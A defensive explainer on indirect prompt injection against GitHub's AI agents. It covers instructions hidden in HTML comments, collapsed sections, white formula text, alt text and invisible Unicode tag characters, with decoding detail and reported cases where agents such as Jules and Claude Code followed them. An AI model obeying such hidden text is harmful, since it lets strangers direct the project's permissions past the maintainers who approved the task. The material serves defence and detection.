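# Hidden instructions to AI agents in GitHub issues and comments

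## What the maintainer sees and what the agent receives

GitHub is a website where people store and develop software together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Maintainers run the project and decide what goes into it, and in a public repository almost anyone with an account can write to them. People open an issue to report a bug, ask a question or suggest a feature. They open a pull request to propose and describe a specific change to the code. They can also comment on both. Outside contributors are the people other than maintainers who do any of this, and a maintainer often knows only their usernames.

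Maintainers now share this reading with AI agents. An agent here is a language model that reads repository content and can act on it with tools. Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to agents. Their paper, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, sorts the agents by four jobs. Triage agents label new issues, rank them and look for duplicates. Code review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. CI agents run inside continuous integration workflows, which automatically build and test a project, and they have a command line and often access to passwords and keys. Coding agents write changes, either in the cloud after someone assigns them an issue or in a developer's editor. Agents in all four jobs commonly hold a GitHub token, a credential that lets software act on the repository.

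A maintainer and an agent can open the same issue and read different things. The maintainer reads the rendered page in a browser. Most agents receive the raw text the author typed, which can include text that never appears on the page. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an issue with gemini-cli, Google's command-line AI tool, that looked on the page like an ordinary bug report about keys with special characters in them. The raw text also contained a note to the agent that checks the project's new issues for duplicates, telling it to copy the workflow's access token to a place where a later step could leak it. The issue was still online in November. Nakibly and Babo's census covers what people posted, so it doesn't establish whether the agent ever obeyed.

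Strangers write issues and comments, and the project's own agents read them while holding the project's permissions. This differs from a README, the file that introduces a project to visitors, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read.

### Indirect prompt injection

The technique behind the gemini-cli note is indirect prompt injection. An attacker who has no direct access to a model places instructions in content that the model will later read, so that it acts for the attacker. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. (He is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and wrote the piece in December 2025.)

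Older software had a similar-looking problem. For years, attackers could type commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into an ordinary web form and have the database run them. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that this kind of fix isn't available for language models. A database handles commands and values as different kinds of thing, but a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the earlier ones, and both the maintainer's instruction and the stranger's bug report reach it as earlier tokens.

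Developers label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they intend the model to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent these labels internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical text wrapped in different labels, then applied them to text whose style and label disagreed. The probes classified text that sounded like a user as user text even when it was labeled as tool output, so a stranger's text can gain authority from its phrasing alone.

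*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not cover designs that enforce a separation, and it does not rule out a model that resists nearly every attack in practice. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation as an open research problem, with the caveat "if attainable", and classes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

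Nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in the wrong place. Detecting hidden text seems much easier, and ordinary software can try to check whether a sentence is visible on the web page before the model reads it.

### One issue, from keyboard to prompt

Take an invented issue with the title "Search box loses focus". Its author types this:

```
The search box loses focus when I press Enter.

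<!-- Reported from a borrowed laptop. -->

I expected to be able to keep typing.
```

The middle line is an HTML comment, a note in the markup that browsers do not display. Using one is legitimate, and GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* explains how to hide content from the rendered page this way. The comment in this example contains no instructions.

GitHub stores the text as typed. Nakibly and Babo point out that a closed issue keeps its text, and that an agent can still read it months later.

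To show the issue in a browser, GitHub first converts the text from Markdown, the lightweight notation its users write in, to HTML, the language of web pages. Under the GitHub Flavored Markdown specification, HTML comments pass through this conversion unchanged. An extension to the rules disables nine tags that alter how a browser interprets whatever follows them, such as the tags for scripts and style sheets, but it does not disable comments. The laptop note is therefore still in the HTML after this step.

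GitHub's specification mentions further processing and sanitization after the conversion but doesn't give the rules. For files in a repository, the README of GitHub's markup library gives more detail: sanitization strips out script tags, inline styles and certain attributes, and later steps add things like emoji, task lists and automatic links. Open-source filters for this job can work from an allowlist. The one documented on RubyDoc.info defines which HTML users may include, and the library underneath it, according to its description on gem.sh, removes whatever the configuration does not explicitly permit. If GitHub handles issues the same way, the laptop note is probably removed at this point. If the note survives, it sits in the page's source code, where the browser ignores it, so the maintainer sees the same page either way.

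This clean-up is meant to keep a stranger's HTML from doing harm in a visitor's browser. It changes only the converted copy, so the stored text still contains everything the clean-up removed.

The agent usually gets its text by another road. Suppose the project runs a triage agent, and the agent's software requests the issue through GitHub's API, the interface through which programs fetch data from the site. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues* lists four formats for the reply:

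| Format | What GitHub returns | The laptop note |
|---|---|---|
| Raw (the default) | The Markdown body | Present |
| Text | A text-only version of the body | GitHub does not specify |
| HTML | HTML rendered from the Markdown | GitHub does not specify |
| Full | All three of the above | Present, in the raw part |

GitHub's API offers the same four formats for comments, again with raw text as the default. Pull request descriptions work the same way because the API treats every pull request as an issue. A developer who doesn't specify a format therefore receives the hidden text.

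A project might be able to filter out hidden text by requesting the text or HTML version, but GitHub describes what these versions are made from without listing what they leave out. The HTML version should lack whatever the clean-up deletes, if the API applies the same clean-up. Nothing in the conversion itself would remove invisible Unicode characters, because the Markdown specification treats any character without a special meaning as plain text and requires the converter to replace only the null character for security reasons. A project that wants to use a format as a filter has to test what the API returns.

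GitHub's 2025 post *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how an API reply becomes part of a prompt in a code editor. A developer asks the editor's assistant what a certain issue is about. The editor sends the model the question, along with standing instructions, some relevant files and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to run the tool that fetches issues. The editor runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Each message travels to the server in its own labelled field, but software there merges the messages into a single text, which the model continues.

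The maintainer sees a title and two sentences about a search box, while the agent also receives the note about the laptop, still inside its comment marks. The marks are a clue that a person may not have seen the note, but nothing requires the model to treat it differently because of them.

### Who starts the agent

Something has to set the agent going, and what that is changes how much the hiding matters.

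Some agents wait for an approval step, an action by a trusted person. One is GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code and opens pull requests in response to issues. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it responds only to people with write access to the repository and filters hidden characters out of issues and comments. A stranger can file an issue, but the agent does nothing with it until someone with write access assigns the issue to the agent or calls on it in a comment. Other agents start on an automatic trigger, a workflow rule that fires when anyone posts. Triage agents typically run this way, and probably have to, because they are meant to sort new issues before a person has to look at them.

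When an issue triggers the agent automatically, hiding an instruction gains the attacker little at first. Nobody reads the issue before the agent does, so a visible instruction would reach the model just as surely. Hiding helps later, when a maintainer skims the issue, sees a normal bug report and leaves it up. Nakibly and Babo found that attackers typically put their hidden text after a plausible visible report, which fits this explanation.

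An approval step relies on the maintainer's judgement, but hidden text doesn't appear in the report the maintainer sees on the screen. The maintainer finds nothing wrong and hands the report to the agent. That decision was sound given what was visible, but the agent also receives the hidden text. If the agent follows the hidden instructions, a stranger who had no right to start it has directed what it does.

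Sometimes a person starts the agent deliberately but hasn't checked the text it will read. For example, a developer who asks an editor's assistant what an issue is about has quite possibly not read the issue. Permission prompts are a separate safeguard. Copilot's command-line agent, for instance, asks before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous, unless the user has granted it wider permission. Such a prompt can catch a harmful action wherever the instruction came from, but it gives the user no information about the text that led to the request.

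### The case for removing hidden text

David C would instead rely mostly on limiting what the agent can do, whatever it has read. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a triage agent could do for a stranger only what the stranger could already do alone, so an attacker would gain little by hiding text. The rule is harder to apply to a coding agent, because a maintainer assigns it an outsider's issue so that it will do what the outsider cannot, such as push a branch to the project's repository. Limits still help (the Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch), but the project also relies on the person who approved the task.

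That is where removing hidden text comes in. If the agent receives only what the maintainer can see, the argument goes, then the maintainer's decision protects the project, because a trusted person has already read whatever reaches the agent. The argument needs four premises:

1. The filter, meaning the software that removes hidden text before the agent reads it, recognises every way of hiding text.
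2. The filter stands on every path by which text reaches the agent.
3. A person reads the text first, and would recognise an attack on reading it.
4. Removing hidden text loses little of value.

A filter has to recognize all, or nearly all, methods of hiding instructions, because an attacker needs only one that it misses. Filtering also has to cover every path to an agent, because a filter on one path does not protect the others. The same issue can reach a triage agent through a workflow, the cloud agent through an assignment, and a developer's assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data.

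The argument for filtering out hidden text assumes that a maintainer will read the remaining text and notice an attack. If the agent runs automatically, no one reads the text first, so the argument fails however good the filter is. If a maintainer must approve the run, the argument depends on the maintainer reading everything and the attack being recognizable. A maintainer might not recognize a feature request with a harmful consequence as an attack, even if its full text is visible.

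A filter that deletes all hidden text could protect a project perfectly and still not be worth installing. Nakibly and Babo found many projects that use hidden comments to instruct and coordinate their own agents, and such a filter would delete those instructions too.

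## Hiding text with markup: comments, collapsed sections and white text

A filter that removes hidden text needs a definition of "hidden" that software can apply. There are at least three candidates: text that GitHub never displays, such as HTML comments; text that it displays only after the reader clicks on something; and text coloured to blend into the background. They differ in how much warning the maintainer gets and in what a project loses if a filter deletes the text.

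None of them takes unusual characters. Ordinary markup is enough, meaning the tags and symbols people use to format a page.

### Text the page never displays

The note about the borrowed laptop in the search-box issue was an HTML comment, which is the simplest way to keep text off the page. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Omer Mayraz, a security researcher, found that an HTML comment on a pull request could carry instructions to Copilot Chat, GitHub's AI assistant. GitHub would notify the repository's owner of new activity as usual, but it would not display the comment's contents. Copilot Chat still read the comment, even when other users asked the questions.

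HTML comments don't look suspicious on GitHub because they are common in ordinary issues and pull requests. Many projects write a template for new issues and pull requests, and GitHub copies the template's text into each new one. Nakibly and Babo explain that template writers routinely put their guidance in HTML comments so that it stays hidden once the author has filled in the form. In a typical example, the user hyperfekt submitted a feature request to Refined GitHub, a project that modifies GitHub's pages, and left the template's comment above the request. The comment asks the author to check that the request suits the project and to include a full web address.

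Bots that review code or update the outside packages a project depends on may also store their state in HTML comments, typically so that they can find their own posts later and continue from there. A maintainer who finds an HTML comment in the raw text therefore has no particular reason to worry, and a project can't raise an alarm at every one. Even after Nakibly and Babo excluded the markers of well-known bots, about 3.4% of issues, pull requests and comments had hidden text, mostly notes to human editors, passages that someone had disabled instead of deleting, and markers for other tools.

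Software can easily find HTML comment marks, but a filter that deletes everything between them may remove too much. GitHub displays a code block exactly as the author typed it, so HTML comments inside it are visible. Someone reporting a bug in a web page may well paste in some of its HTML, comments included, and the filter would delete evidence the maintainer can see. The filter therefore has to identify which parts of the Markdown are code before it deletes anything.

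Text can also disappear in the clean-up that follows the conversion to HTML. The clean-up deletes some markup along with the text inside it, but keeps the text when it deletes other markup. Sanitize, the library underneath the filter on RubyDoc.info, removes a tag that is not on the allowlist but keeps the words inside it, so a sentence wrapped in an invented tag still appears on the page.

An attribute is a setting written inside a tag, such as the address in a link, and its value can be any text. When the clean-up drops an attribute, however, it drops the value too, so a sentence placed in an attribute that the site doesn't permit appears in the raw text but not on the page. GitHub lists `class` and `id`, two very common attributes, among those it removes from files. Hardly anyone has a good reason to write prose in such an attribute, so a filter could delete it and lose almost nothing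 useful.

It is less clear whether the contents of script tags are hidden. The allowlist on RubyDoc.info singles out these tags for removal along with their contents. But GitHub's Markdown conversion disables script tags before the clean-up, and if it does this by turning them into plain text, the contents would appear on the page. The published list is also only a guide to what the live site does. For example, it omits the `picture` tag, which GitHub describes as supported.

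Anyone who suspects hidden text in a repository's Markdown file, such as a README, can click GitHub's "Code" button to see the source as an agent would. GitHub's writing guide describes this button only for files.

### Text that appears after a click

Authors can collapse part of a GitHub issue or comment with a `details` tag. According to GitHub's *Organizing information with collapsed sections*, the tag hides its contents until the reader clicks a small arrow beside a label that the author writes. The author can also set a section to start open. GitHub suggests collapsed sections for technical details that not every reader will need. For example, an author might collapse a two-hundred-line error log.

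According to GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*, anyone with write access to a repository can minimise other people's comments, for instance because they are off-topic, outdated or resolved. The page then shows a notice that someone has minimised the comment, and anyone with read access can click to expand it. In April 2026, GitHub added "Low Quality" as a reason, because labels such as "Spam" and "Abuse" didn't fit the growing volume of comments that are merely unhelpful (*New Low Quality option in the Hide comment menu*, 2026).

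GitHub also folds long threads by itself. It keeps the beginning and the end and puts the middle behind a "Load more" button. *Bookmarklet*, a post on the site meyerweb.com from early 2024, calls the button pretty easy to miss for anyone scrolling quickly, and offers a small script that clicks it until the whole thread has loaded. GitHub later changed its pages in a way that broke the script. The follow-up, *Bookmarklet* (2025), supplies a new one and still wishes for a built-in option. hyperfekt's feature request was about the same problem, and adds that the browser's search function misses the comments that haven't loaded. (One person replied that long discussions are slow to display and that the middle is usually not what they came for, which is presumably why GitHub folds it.)

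It makes more sense to call folded text unread than hidden, and the remedy is for someone to read it. Someone who writes a collapsed section can count on some readers not opening it. But unlike the laptop note, each of these methods leaves a sign on the page that there is more to read, and readers can bring it up with one click, or several in a long thread.

A filter that removed every collapsed section would also remove the error logs that reporters put there, and the log may be the most useful part of the report for a coding agent. If the filter keeps these sections, the agent gets text that the maintainer may have approved without reading. A project that relies on an approval step probably has to keep collapsed sections and require approvers to open them before approving a task.

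Minimised comments call for the opposite treatment. An agent can usually do without them, because someone with write access has already decided that people needn't read them. However, the agent's software has to filter them out. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments* shows a `minimized` field alongside the comment's text in its sample replies, which suggests that GitHub marks such comments but still sends them. If a developer doesn't check the field, a comment that a moderator dismissed as spam reaches the model looking like any other. This can cause problems even without an attacker. A moderator might minimise a comment because its plan is out of date, and an agent that reads the comment could carry out the old plan.

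In a long thread, the agent can see less than the maintainer as well as more. The API returns an issue's comments in ascending order of ID number, in practice oldest first, 30 at a time unless the software asks for up to 100. Software that makes only one request for a thread of 200 comments therefore gets the first 30, or at most the first 100. A maintainer who opens the same issue in a browser sees the beginning and the end, but has to load the middle. The agent may then read comments from the middle that the maintainer never loaded, and miss the last comment, which may record a decision to do something else.

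### Text the eye cannot pick out

CSS is the language that sets the colours, sizes and layout of a web page. On a site that lets authors use it freely, they can hide a paragraph by telling the browser not to display it, setting the text size to zero, or making the text white on a white background. GitHub's clean-up deletes the styling but keeps the paragraph, so the maintainer sees the text the author meant to hide. The published allowlist still permits the old `color` attribute, but not the `font` tag it was mostly used with.

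Users can also colour text with mathematical formulas. In May 2022, GitHub began to typeset formulas written in LaTeX, the notation that mathematicians use for their papers (*Render mathematical expressions in Markdown*, 2022). MathJax, a JavaScript program, draws the formulas on the page. GitHub's *Writing mathematical expressions* lists issues, pull requests and Markdown files among the places where this works.

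People have coloured text on GitHub by putting ordinary words in a LaTeX formula and applying LaTeX's colour commands. The blogger pauljnav (2026) wanted to colour command names in documentation, and reports in *Coloring Text in GitHub Markdown* that the method works in READMEs, issues and the labels of collapsed sections. A revision two days later adds pull requests. The same commands can also make text the colour of the page.

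White text is less reliably hidden than an HTML comment. The author can't set the colour of the page behind the letters, and ellemenno's test page *github flavored markdown testing*, last updated in November 2024, shows that coloured boxes behind the text don't work either. White letters that are invisible in GitHub's light theme are therefore easy to see for a maintainer who uses the dark theme. They also take up space, so a long passage should leave an odd gap in the report.

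The best-known demonstration took place on GitLab. In May 2025, Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* described ways to hide instructions from people but not from GitLab's AI assistant, Duo. One method was to put white text in comments and descriptions using KaTeX, a library that typesets formulas, as MathJax does. The text was invisible on the page, but Duo read it. GitLab has since patched the attack. The demonstration is only indirect evidence about GitHub, but GitHub also typesets formulas, and has a colour command and an assistant that reads the source. Nakibly and Babo searched issues only for HTML comments, so they could not have found white text there. They did look for it in two million READMEs, and found it in 29.

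It is easier for a filter to remove all coloured formulas than to work out which ones contain hidden text. To work that out, the filter would have to compare the letters with a background that differs from one reader to the next, and know how far each colour command reaches. According to MathJax, the standard command changes the colour of everything after it, whereas the default in its version 2 coloured only the words passed to it. pauljnav calls colouring text this way a workaround that GitHub doesn't fully support, so few bug reports are likely to depend on it. If removing the formulas loses too much, a project could instead delete the colour commands from the copy that the maintainer reads, which makes the words visible. Deleting them only from the agent's copy would achieve nothing, because the agent can read the words in any colour.

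### The same file on other sites

READMEs also appear outside GitHub, in code editors, on documentation sites and on package registries, which distribute software for developers to install. Each has its own rules about markup. Nakibly and Babo say that these places apply the CSS that GitHub strips out, so a paragraph that is visible on GitHub can be hidden elsewhere.

That is true of some sites but not all. CTAN, an archive of software for the typesetting system TeX, publishes a list of the tags and attributes it permits in Markdown, which allows `style`, the attribute that carries CSS, on many ordinary tags. Redmine, another issue tracker, starts from the same allowlist as the one on RubyDoc.info but also permits some CSS properties, including height and font size, according to its source code on Code Climate. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, introduced a tool for cleaning up READMEs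 in *Nicely presented markup*, partly to protect visitors from "unsightly inline styles". The post is old (npm then had well over 100,000 packages), so the registry may work differently today. Some sites copy GitHub, and unified's *rehype-sanitize*, a library that developers can build into their own sites, follows GitHub's style of clean-up by default.

The sites also render other markup differently. Sanitize, as configured in the published filter, removes an unknown tag but keeps the words inside, while CTAN shows the tag on the page as text. pauljnav warns that VS Code, a widely used editor, renders Markdown differently from GitHub's website. Even HTML comments are sometimes visible. IssueHunt, a site that carries copies of GitHub issues, shows the template's comment as ordinary text at the top of its copy of hyperfekt's feature request.

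So the raw text alone doesn't show whether a sentence is hidden, because that also depends on where the person is reading. For issues and comments that is usually github.com, so a filter can reasonably follow GitHub's rules. READMEs are harder because people also read them on other sites. A developer might read a package's README on a registry that honours CSS, decide that the package looks fine, and ask a coding agent to install it. The agent reads the file itself, including any paragraph that the registry's page didn't show. A filter built around GitHub's rules would classify that paragraph as visible and let it through.

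### Image descriptions

People who add an image to an issue can attach alt text, which GitHub defines as a short text equivalent of the information in the image. The alt text is hidden from most readers, who see the image instead. But maintainers hear it if they use a screen reader, which is software that reads a page aloud.

The published allowlist keeps alt text, since removing it would make pages worse for blind users. It also keeps the `title` attribute, which browsers usually show when the mouse rests on an element, and `aria-label`, which also gives screen readers a description. Unlike the attributes that GitHub drops, all three have legitimate uses, but they can also hold a sentence that most people looking at the page will miss.

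Deleting alt text from the agent's copy wouldn't affect blind readers, who use the page, but an agent that receives an issue's text without the pictures could lose its only clue to what a screenshot shows. Alt text is meant to be short, but a length limit that allowed GitHub's own 23-word example would also leave room for an instruction. Showing alt text next to the image before a maintainer approves a task would be safer than guessing from its length, and it would keep the description for the agent.

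### What the API's copies would still carry

GitHub doesn't list what the API's text-only and HTML versions leave out, so this has to be inferred from how the components work. The Sanitize library removes HTML comments by default, according to its GitHub page, because Internet Explorer could run scripts placed inside certain comments. The allowlist on RubyDoc.info doesn't change this default. If the API applies the same clean-up, the HTML version should contain no comments or forbidden attributes.

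The HTML version should still contain nearly all hidden text other than comments. Collapsed sections remain because the clean-up permits the `details` tag. Coloured formulas probably remain too, since MathJax draws them from their source in the reader's browser. The text-only version is harder to predict. It would lack comments if GitHub produces it from the cleaned HTML, but GitHub might produce it directly from the Markdown. Requesting the HTML version is therefore a plausible way to remove HTML comments, once a project has tested it, but it would do little to remove other hidden text.

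In the table, "probably" marks an inference from the published code and documentation, and "unclear" means that they don't settle the matter.

| Method | What GitHub's page shows | What the raw text holds | Still in the text-only copy? | Still in the HTML copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Nothing | The whole comment, with its marks | Probably not | Probably not |
| Attribute that GitHub drops | Nothing | The attribute and its value | Probably not | Probably not |
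| Contents of a script tag | Unclear | The tag and its contents | Unclear | Unclear |
| Collapsed section | A label and an arrow, then the text after a click | All of the text | Probably | Probably |
| Minimised comment | A notice, then the comment after a click | The comment, probably unchanged | Probably | Probably |
| Middle of a long thread | A "Load more" button | Every comment, if the software requests every batch | Probably, on the same condition | Probably, on the same condition |
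| White text in a formula | An apparent gap on the light theme, readable text on the dark theme | The words and the colour command | Probably | Probably |
| Text hidden with CSS | The text, in plain view | The text and its styling | Probably | Probably, without the styling |
| Alt text | The image | The description and the image's address | Unclear | Probably, as an attribute |

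## Hiding text with invisible Unicode characters

Invisible Unicode characters usually don't show up even in the raw text, so a maintainer who opens it to check for hidden instructions may not see them, though they could read an HTML comment there. The characters also need no markup, so a filter that searches for comment marks or styling will miss them.

### Why some characters have no shape

The Unicode standard gives each character a number, its code point, so that text typed on one computer reads the same on another. People write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+", so the letter A is U+0041. Most characters have a shape, which a font supplies, but some are invisible and only affect the text around them. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes invisible characters that permit a line break, keep two letters apart or change the order in which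 letters appear.

Software that doesn't support an invisible Unicode character normally displays nothing in its place. This is meant as a silent fallback, as Freytag, Davis and Scherer explain in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (2026). This fallback also lets someone put a hundred of these characters in the middle of a bug report without changing how the page looks.

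Tag characters are the easiest to hide a message in. They occupy the block from U+E0000 to U+E007F and mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so an author can spell out sentences in them. They were originally meant to label the language of a passage. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* now recommends HTML or similar markup for that, and lists flag emoji as a remaining use. The flag of England, for example, is a black flag followed by the tag characters for g, b, e, n and g, and then a tag character that ends the sequence.

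Zero-width characters have more everyday uses. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages that don't put spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. The zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting, which Persian and Arabic spelling sometimes requires. The zero-width joiner makes letters connect and can combine several emoji into one. None of these characters stands for a letter, so hiding a message in them requires a code. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1, with eight of them for each letter, so a 12-character message became 96 invisible characters.

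A variation selector is a Unicode character that sets which version of the preceding character is displayed. For example, one selector displays the double exclamation mark as plain text and another displays it as an emoji. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, and according to the Unicode Consortium, most have no visible effect in almost all contexts. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte, and a sequence of them can encode any data.

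Direction controls rearrange text instead of hiding it. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so a sentence that mixes either with English may need invisible marks to display in the right order. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) shows how the same marks can mislead code reviewers. In one example, a line appears to shift a number's bits to the right but shifts them to the left, because the marks reverse the operator on the screen. The reviewer sees the characters in the displayed order, but the computer and an agent read them in the stored order.

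### Decoding one hidden letter

The tag counterpart of A is U+E0041, which is A's own number plus E0000. Most text on the web is in UTF-8, an encoding that turns each code point into between one and four bytes. An ordinary A takes one byte and a tag A takes four:

```
Character     Code point    Bytes in UTF-8
A             U+0041        41
Tag A         U+E0041       F3 A0 81 81

To decode:    E0041 - E0000 = 0041, which is A
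```

A scanner can pick out every code point between E0000 and E007F, subtract E0000 from each and print the result as ordinary letters. A scanner that works on raw bytes can look for F3 A0 followed by 80 or 81, because every tag character starts that way.

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates hidden text with a harmless file. In a browser, the file looked like an empty pair of square brackets, but a short script listed twelve tag characters inside them that spelled the blog's name. One commenter posted the file's 51 bytes: 48 for the hidden name, two for the brackets and one for the line break. Several other commenters saw a string of accented letters and symbols because their software had guessed the wrong encoding. Mark Liberman, replying to them, thought it would be safer if browsers always displayed tag characters as gibberish.

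Tag characters aren't proof of an attack, because some flag emoji also contain them. Robust Intelligence's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* (2024) suggests a detection rule that triggers at about ten tag characters. England's flag contains six, so two of these flags in the same issue would cause a false alarm. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published a scanner that avoids this by looking for more than ten tag characters in a row.

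Other invisible characters, such as zero-width characters and variation selectors, are harder to decode than tag characters. A scanner can report a long run of them, but their meaning depends on the encoding the author chose. Rehberger's scanner prints messages hidden in tag characters but only reports that the other characters are present.

### How the bytes reach a model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A common word may be a single token, while many tokenizers break a rare character into its bytes. Tokenization doesn't depend on whether a font has a shape for the character.

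Robust Intelligence, citing the researcher Rich Harang, explains that a model can read tag characters as words because the tokenizer splits each one into a part that marks it as a tag and a part that corresponds to the original letter. The model can then ignore the first part. This is plausible because the tag characters for letters all share their first three bytes and differ only in the last, so the hidden text is a simple substitution cipher. Rehberger supposes that models learned to read it because such characters appeared in their training data.

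Models respond differently to hidden text because it can fail at several points. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) distinguish between characters that never reach the model and characters that the model receives but doesn't obey. They infer that OpenAI deletes tag characters before its GPT-5 models receive the text. They attribute the lack of response from Meta's Llama models and some of Mistral's to tokenizers that don't pass the characters on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B received the hidden text in full but never acted on it, while the larger Qwen3-235B acted on it every time, which suggests that the smaller model wasn't capable enough.

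Someone who sees only a model's replies can't tell whether the invisible characters were deleted before the model read them or the model was too weak to follow the hidden text. The difference matters to a defender because deletion protects the project regardless of the model, while a model's weakness protects it only until someone upgrades the model.

Graves found that Anthropic's models were generally better at following instructions hidden in tag characters, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed those encoded in zero-width characters and almost never those in tags. He suggests that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently. OpenAI's filter is a simpler explanation for why GPT-5.2 rarely followed the tags. If that is right, the filter removes tag characters but not zero-width ones.

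### From a chatbot trick to coding agents

Riley Goodside, a security researcher, made the method public on 11 January 2024. He showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in tag characters inside pasted text. In his example, it generated an image. Another user soon pointed out that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was also affected.

Rehberger reported the behaviour to the major model vendors, including Google in February 2024, and in 2025 he turned to coding agents. That August he published one report a day, each on a different AI tool that was vulnerable to some form of prompt injection (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

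The report closest to a maintainer's situation is *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger wrote a GitHub issue that visibly asked for a trivial code comment. In hidden tag characters, the issue also asked Jules, Google's coding agent, to add a function, then compile and run it. Jules did all of it. When he assigned the issue by labeling it, Jules copied the text with the hidden characters intact, and its own interface didn't display them either. The hidden request appeared in the plan Jules wrote before starting work, so a careful user could have caught it there, but in the first demonstration the plan was approved automatically.

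The label in that demonstration is an approval step, and the person who applied it would have seen only the harmless request.

The companies disagreed about whose job it was to fix this:

- OpenAI was the only vendor Rehberger knew of that had dealt with it in the model or its API, which protects every product built on them.
- Anthropic, as far as he knew, didn't intend to change its models, so the makers of each product had to filter the text themselves.
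- Sourcegraph, which makes the coding agent Amp, heard from him in June 2025 and soon began to sanitize the input, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*.
- Amazon heard from him on 5 July 2025 about its coding assistant, which uses Claude models. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* gives 8 August as the date by which Amazon reported a fix.
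- Google had not fixed Jules when Rehberger published. In October 2025 it also declined to change Gemini after the security company FireTail reported the same weakness. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google called it social engineering, which leaves the responsibility with users.

Users probably can't do much about text that no screen displays. Fixing one product also doesn't protect others built on the same model, and Rehberger kept finding others that were vulnerable. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, from February 2026, he tested skills, which are files of instructions that give an agent an extra ability. He took a skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added a line in tag characters. With approval prompts for commands switched off, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, followed the line and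 ran a command from it.

When he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic had done this on purpose, and the claude.ai website still had no such protection for skills. He also scanned two public collections of skills and found nothing malicious, only ordinary emoji and some test cases for security scanners.

### How often models follow it

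Aiersilan and colleagues wanted to help teachers. Their tool adds an invisible request to a homework assignment, so that a chatbot's answer will contain a telltale phrase if a student pastes the assignment in. They gave each model four assignments, three times each, in tests that ended in July 2026. The Gemini, Grok and older Claude models produced the phrase every time, and the GPT-5 models never did. (The published ratings also draw on vendors' statements and other people's tests.)

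In August tests of newer models, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden request in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of receiving it. Claude Opus 5 read the request, told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, and didn't act on them.

Graves got very different results earlier in the year. He hid a wrong answer in each of 30 trivia questions and collected 8,308 replies from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Without hints or tools, no model gave the hidden answer more than 1.1% of the time. One of the five was Claude Opus 4, which belongs to the Claude 4 family that Aiersilan and colleagues rate as fully compliant.

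The two studies asked for different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can answer a homework question and add a phrase at the end, but it can't give both a right and a wrong answer to a trivia question. Graves also counted a reply as following the hidden instruction only if it left out the visible answer. An attacker who wants an agent to fix the bug and do one more thing is making a request closer to the homework phrase, so the 1.1% is weak evidence that a project is safe. But the phrase was harmless and sat in the user's own message, so models may well follow a harmful request in a fetched issue less often.

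Graves also tested models that could run Python code, as many GitHub agents can. Tools alone raised the figure to between 0 and 11%. When the prompt also told the models which characters to look for, Claude Opus 4 followed the instructions hidden in tag characters in every trial. Models with tools typically wrote a few lines of code to decode the message. Someone who files an issue can't add such a hint to the agent's standing instructions, but can put one in the issue's visible text. Rehberger found that a short visible lead-in made the hidden instructions more reliable against both Amp and Amazon's assistant. A maintainer would see a lead-in that introduces nothing, which is one of the few visible signs of this method.

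A sentence from the user can also make models less likely to follow hidden instructions. Aiersilan and colleagues tried three ways of telling the August models to ignore instructions inside the pasted text, and the telltale phrase then appeared in only 4 of 51 trials. That is a large improvement, but that failure rate would still be too high for an agent that reads every new issue.

### Two million READMEs, decoded by hand

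Hiding text with invisible Unicode works on some models. The best evidence on whether people do this on GitHub comes from Nakibly and Babo, who searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. They found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them (0.09%), in 1,797 separate places. A classifier can't judge such text from the raw characters, so they decoded and reviewed every instance by hand.

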